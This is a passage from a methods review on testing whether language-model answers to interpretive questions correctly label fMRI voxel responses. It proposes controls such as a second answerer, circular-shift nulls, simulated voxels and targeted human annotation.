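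Successful causal tests don't resolve this objection. When Antonello and colleagues looked for stories that would raise activity in the parahippocampal place area but not in the two other place regions, the explanation that worked in one participant was "unappetizing foods". One voxel's explanation was "birthdays", and the voxel responded more during paragraphs about birthdays. Antonello and colleagues think a birthday area would be surprising and suggest that the voxel responds to something more general, such as social gatherings. "Birthdays" is therefore probably the wrong description, even though it passed the test.

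A single question rarely describes a voxel completely. A model using only the best of the 606 candidate questions for each voxel had about half the test correlation of the full model, which did better on 79 per cent of voxels.

Richard Antonello suggests in *Language Models* that brain activity may seem to encode words a listener hasn't heard yet because language is statistically regular, not because the brain is predicting them. A "journey" column could likewise predict a voxel's activity because the voxel responds to something that usually accompanies journeys in stories.

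An ill-fitting question and a wrong answer require different tests. Suppose a question about journeys has a weight of 0.30 for a voxel with the answerer's answers and 0.28 with human answers. Answer errors then have little to do with the weight. If adding a question about physical movement, also with human answers, lowers the journey weight to 0.04, "journey" was a poor description of the voxel. A better answerer would not have revealed this, because the original weight would have barely changed. If the weight had instead fallen to 0.04 when human answers replaced the answerer's, the claim about journeys would have rested on answer errors.

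Much of the rest of the review concerns whether QA-35 predicts better than LLaMA's hidden states. Nastase suggests reducing those hidden states to 35 dimensions, since a small model may do well on limited data whether or not it is interpretable. He also points out that a reported 43 per cent gain is only a rise from about 0.015 to 0.025.

### Refitting with another answerer

New brain recordings are expensive. A cheaper control is to answer the same questions with a model from another family, refit the regression on the new answers, and correlate the two weight maps for each question. Benara and colleagues already have most of what they need for this, because they collected separate answers from Mistral and LLaMA before averaging them.

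Comparing weight maps fitted with two language models' answers requires a baseline, because the weights also vary with the brain data. Researchers can fit one model's answers separately to each half of the recordings and measure how well the two maps agree. If maps fitted to the same recordings with different models' answers agree less than that, the answers differ in ways that matter for the claim, either because one model is wrong or because the question is open to interpretation.

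Indirect evidence suggests that this kind of agreement is informative. Antonello and colleagues built two encoding models for each voxel, one from the hidden states of the language model LLaMA and the other from those of OPT. The better the two models' predictions agreed, the more the voxel's response tended to rise during its paragraph. As in the proposed check, the two encoding models used the same brain data and differed only in the language model, but they used hidden states instead of answers.

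Agreement between answerers is weaker evidence than disagreement, because answerers can share mistakes. Suppose a second answerer makes only 60 of the first one's 90 scenery mistakes and otherwise gives the same answers. If location is the only question and the assumptions about the brain are the same as before, the two answerers' maps have a correlation of 0.97, but the first map's correlation with the true location map is still only 0.78.

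A model from another company can still make the same errors. Kim and colleagues found that a Google model and a model from the company Writer chose the same wrong option on 99.9 per cent of the questions that both got wrong, although the researchers knew of no public connection between the two. Comparing models' errors on a small human-labelled sample is therefore a better way to choose a second answerer than going by brand.

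A stronger model also cannot simply replace the human annotators. When Kim and colleagues used one model's answers as the answer key, the key overstated the accuracy of weaker models, because mistakes they shared with it counted as correct. It understated the accuracy of stronger models, because their correct answers were marked wrong wherever the key was mistaken.

### Shuffled answers and artificial voxels

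Running the analysis on scrambled answers shows what it produces when the answers are unrelated to the brain data. Neighbouring windows have similar answers and brain responses change slowly, so the scrambling has to preserve the similarity between neighbours, which shuffling individual windows would destroy. A *circular shift* moves the whole answer matrix within each story by, say, three minutes, and puts the answers pushed past the end at the beginning. This keeps the share of yes answers, the correlations between questions and nearly all of the similarity between neighbours. Repeating the analysis with different shifts gives a range of chance results for the prediction scores, the weights and the agreement between participants.

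In *Do Language Models Align with Brains?*, Jia (2026) applied controls of this kind to language model features, mostly using electrode and magnetic brain recordings. Of 414 comparisons, 196 beat a simple baseline, but none also beat the best of the scrambled and random controls. Circular shifts were among the controls that most often scored highest.

The result is a reason to be cautious about prediction scores, but it does not prove that language models fail to predict brain activity. Only 35 of the 414 comparisons had a positive correlation to begin with, and beating the best of several controls is a strict requirement. None of the features were answers to questions.

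A shuffle can't reveal a wrong label. If the column labeled "location" actually tracks scenery and the voxel responds to scenery, the real column will still predict the voxel's response much better than its shifted versions do.

Jia also implanted an artificial signal in simulated data to test whether the analysis could find it. Question-based studies could use a similar control. Researchers could simulate a voxel whose response is the human answers to the location question plus noise, then fit the model with the answerer's answers. If the scenery question gets much of the weight, errors in the answers have moved it there. This control requires human answers for some stretches of story but no new brain data, and it directly measures how the errors affect the map.

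### Questions with known answers

A program can answer some questions exactly from the transcript, such as whether a window contains a number word. Researchers can put the same questions to the answerer and compare the map from its answers with the map from the program's. A large difference on such an easy question would cast doubt on the answerer's other answers, but a small difference would be little evidence that it is reliable on questions about skepticism or intention.

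Questions whose correct answer is always no, such as the earlier one about submarines, can show whether the model's mistakes are systematic, as well as whether it leans towards yes. If the mistakes were random, the column of answers to such a question would predict brain responses no better than its circular shifts do. If the real column consistently predicts them better, the mistakes must depend on something the brain also responds to, which is direct evidence of systematic error. This test requires no human labels beyond a search of the transcript.

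### Human answers where a weight comes from

When a study can afford only a few hundred human answers, it makes sense to use some of them on the windows that contribute most to a claim. Suppose the claim is that a voxel encodes locations. People could label 100 windows where the language model answered yes and an especially strong response followed after the usual delay, along with 100 random windows where the model answered yes, without knowing which group each window belongs to.

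In the location example, half of the random yes windows contain a location. If the voxel responds to locations, the share should be higher among windows with strong responses. If its response has a correlation of 0.14 with the true answers and the rest of the response is normally distributed noise, the share would be about 70 per cent in the top tenth. If scenery caused the false yeses and the voxel responded equally strongly to scenery instead, the share would be about 30 per cent. A hundred windows in each group are enough to distinguish these cases, though overlapping windows from the same moment shouldn't count separately.

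Reading the incorrect yes answers can also show what they have in common, which may suggest a better question. But the strong-response windows aren't a random sample, so their error rate isn't a reliable estimate of the answerer's overall error rate.

For QA-35, Singh and colleagues asked researchers to rate how important each question would be for predicting brain responses, and 12 replied. Questions about technical terminology and cultural references predicted much better than these experts expected. The brain may respond to these properties more than the theories suggest, or the answerer may say yes to something simpler, such as rare words or names. The same check could help decide between these explanations, with people answering the two questions for the text windows that contributed to their weights.
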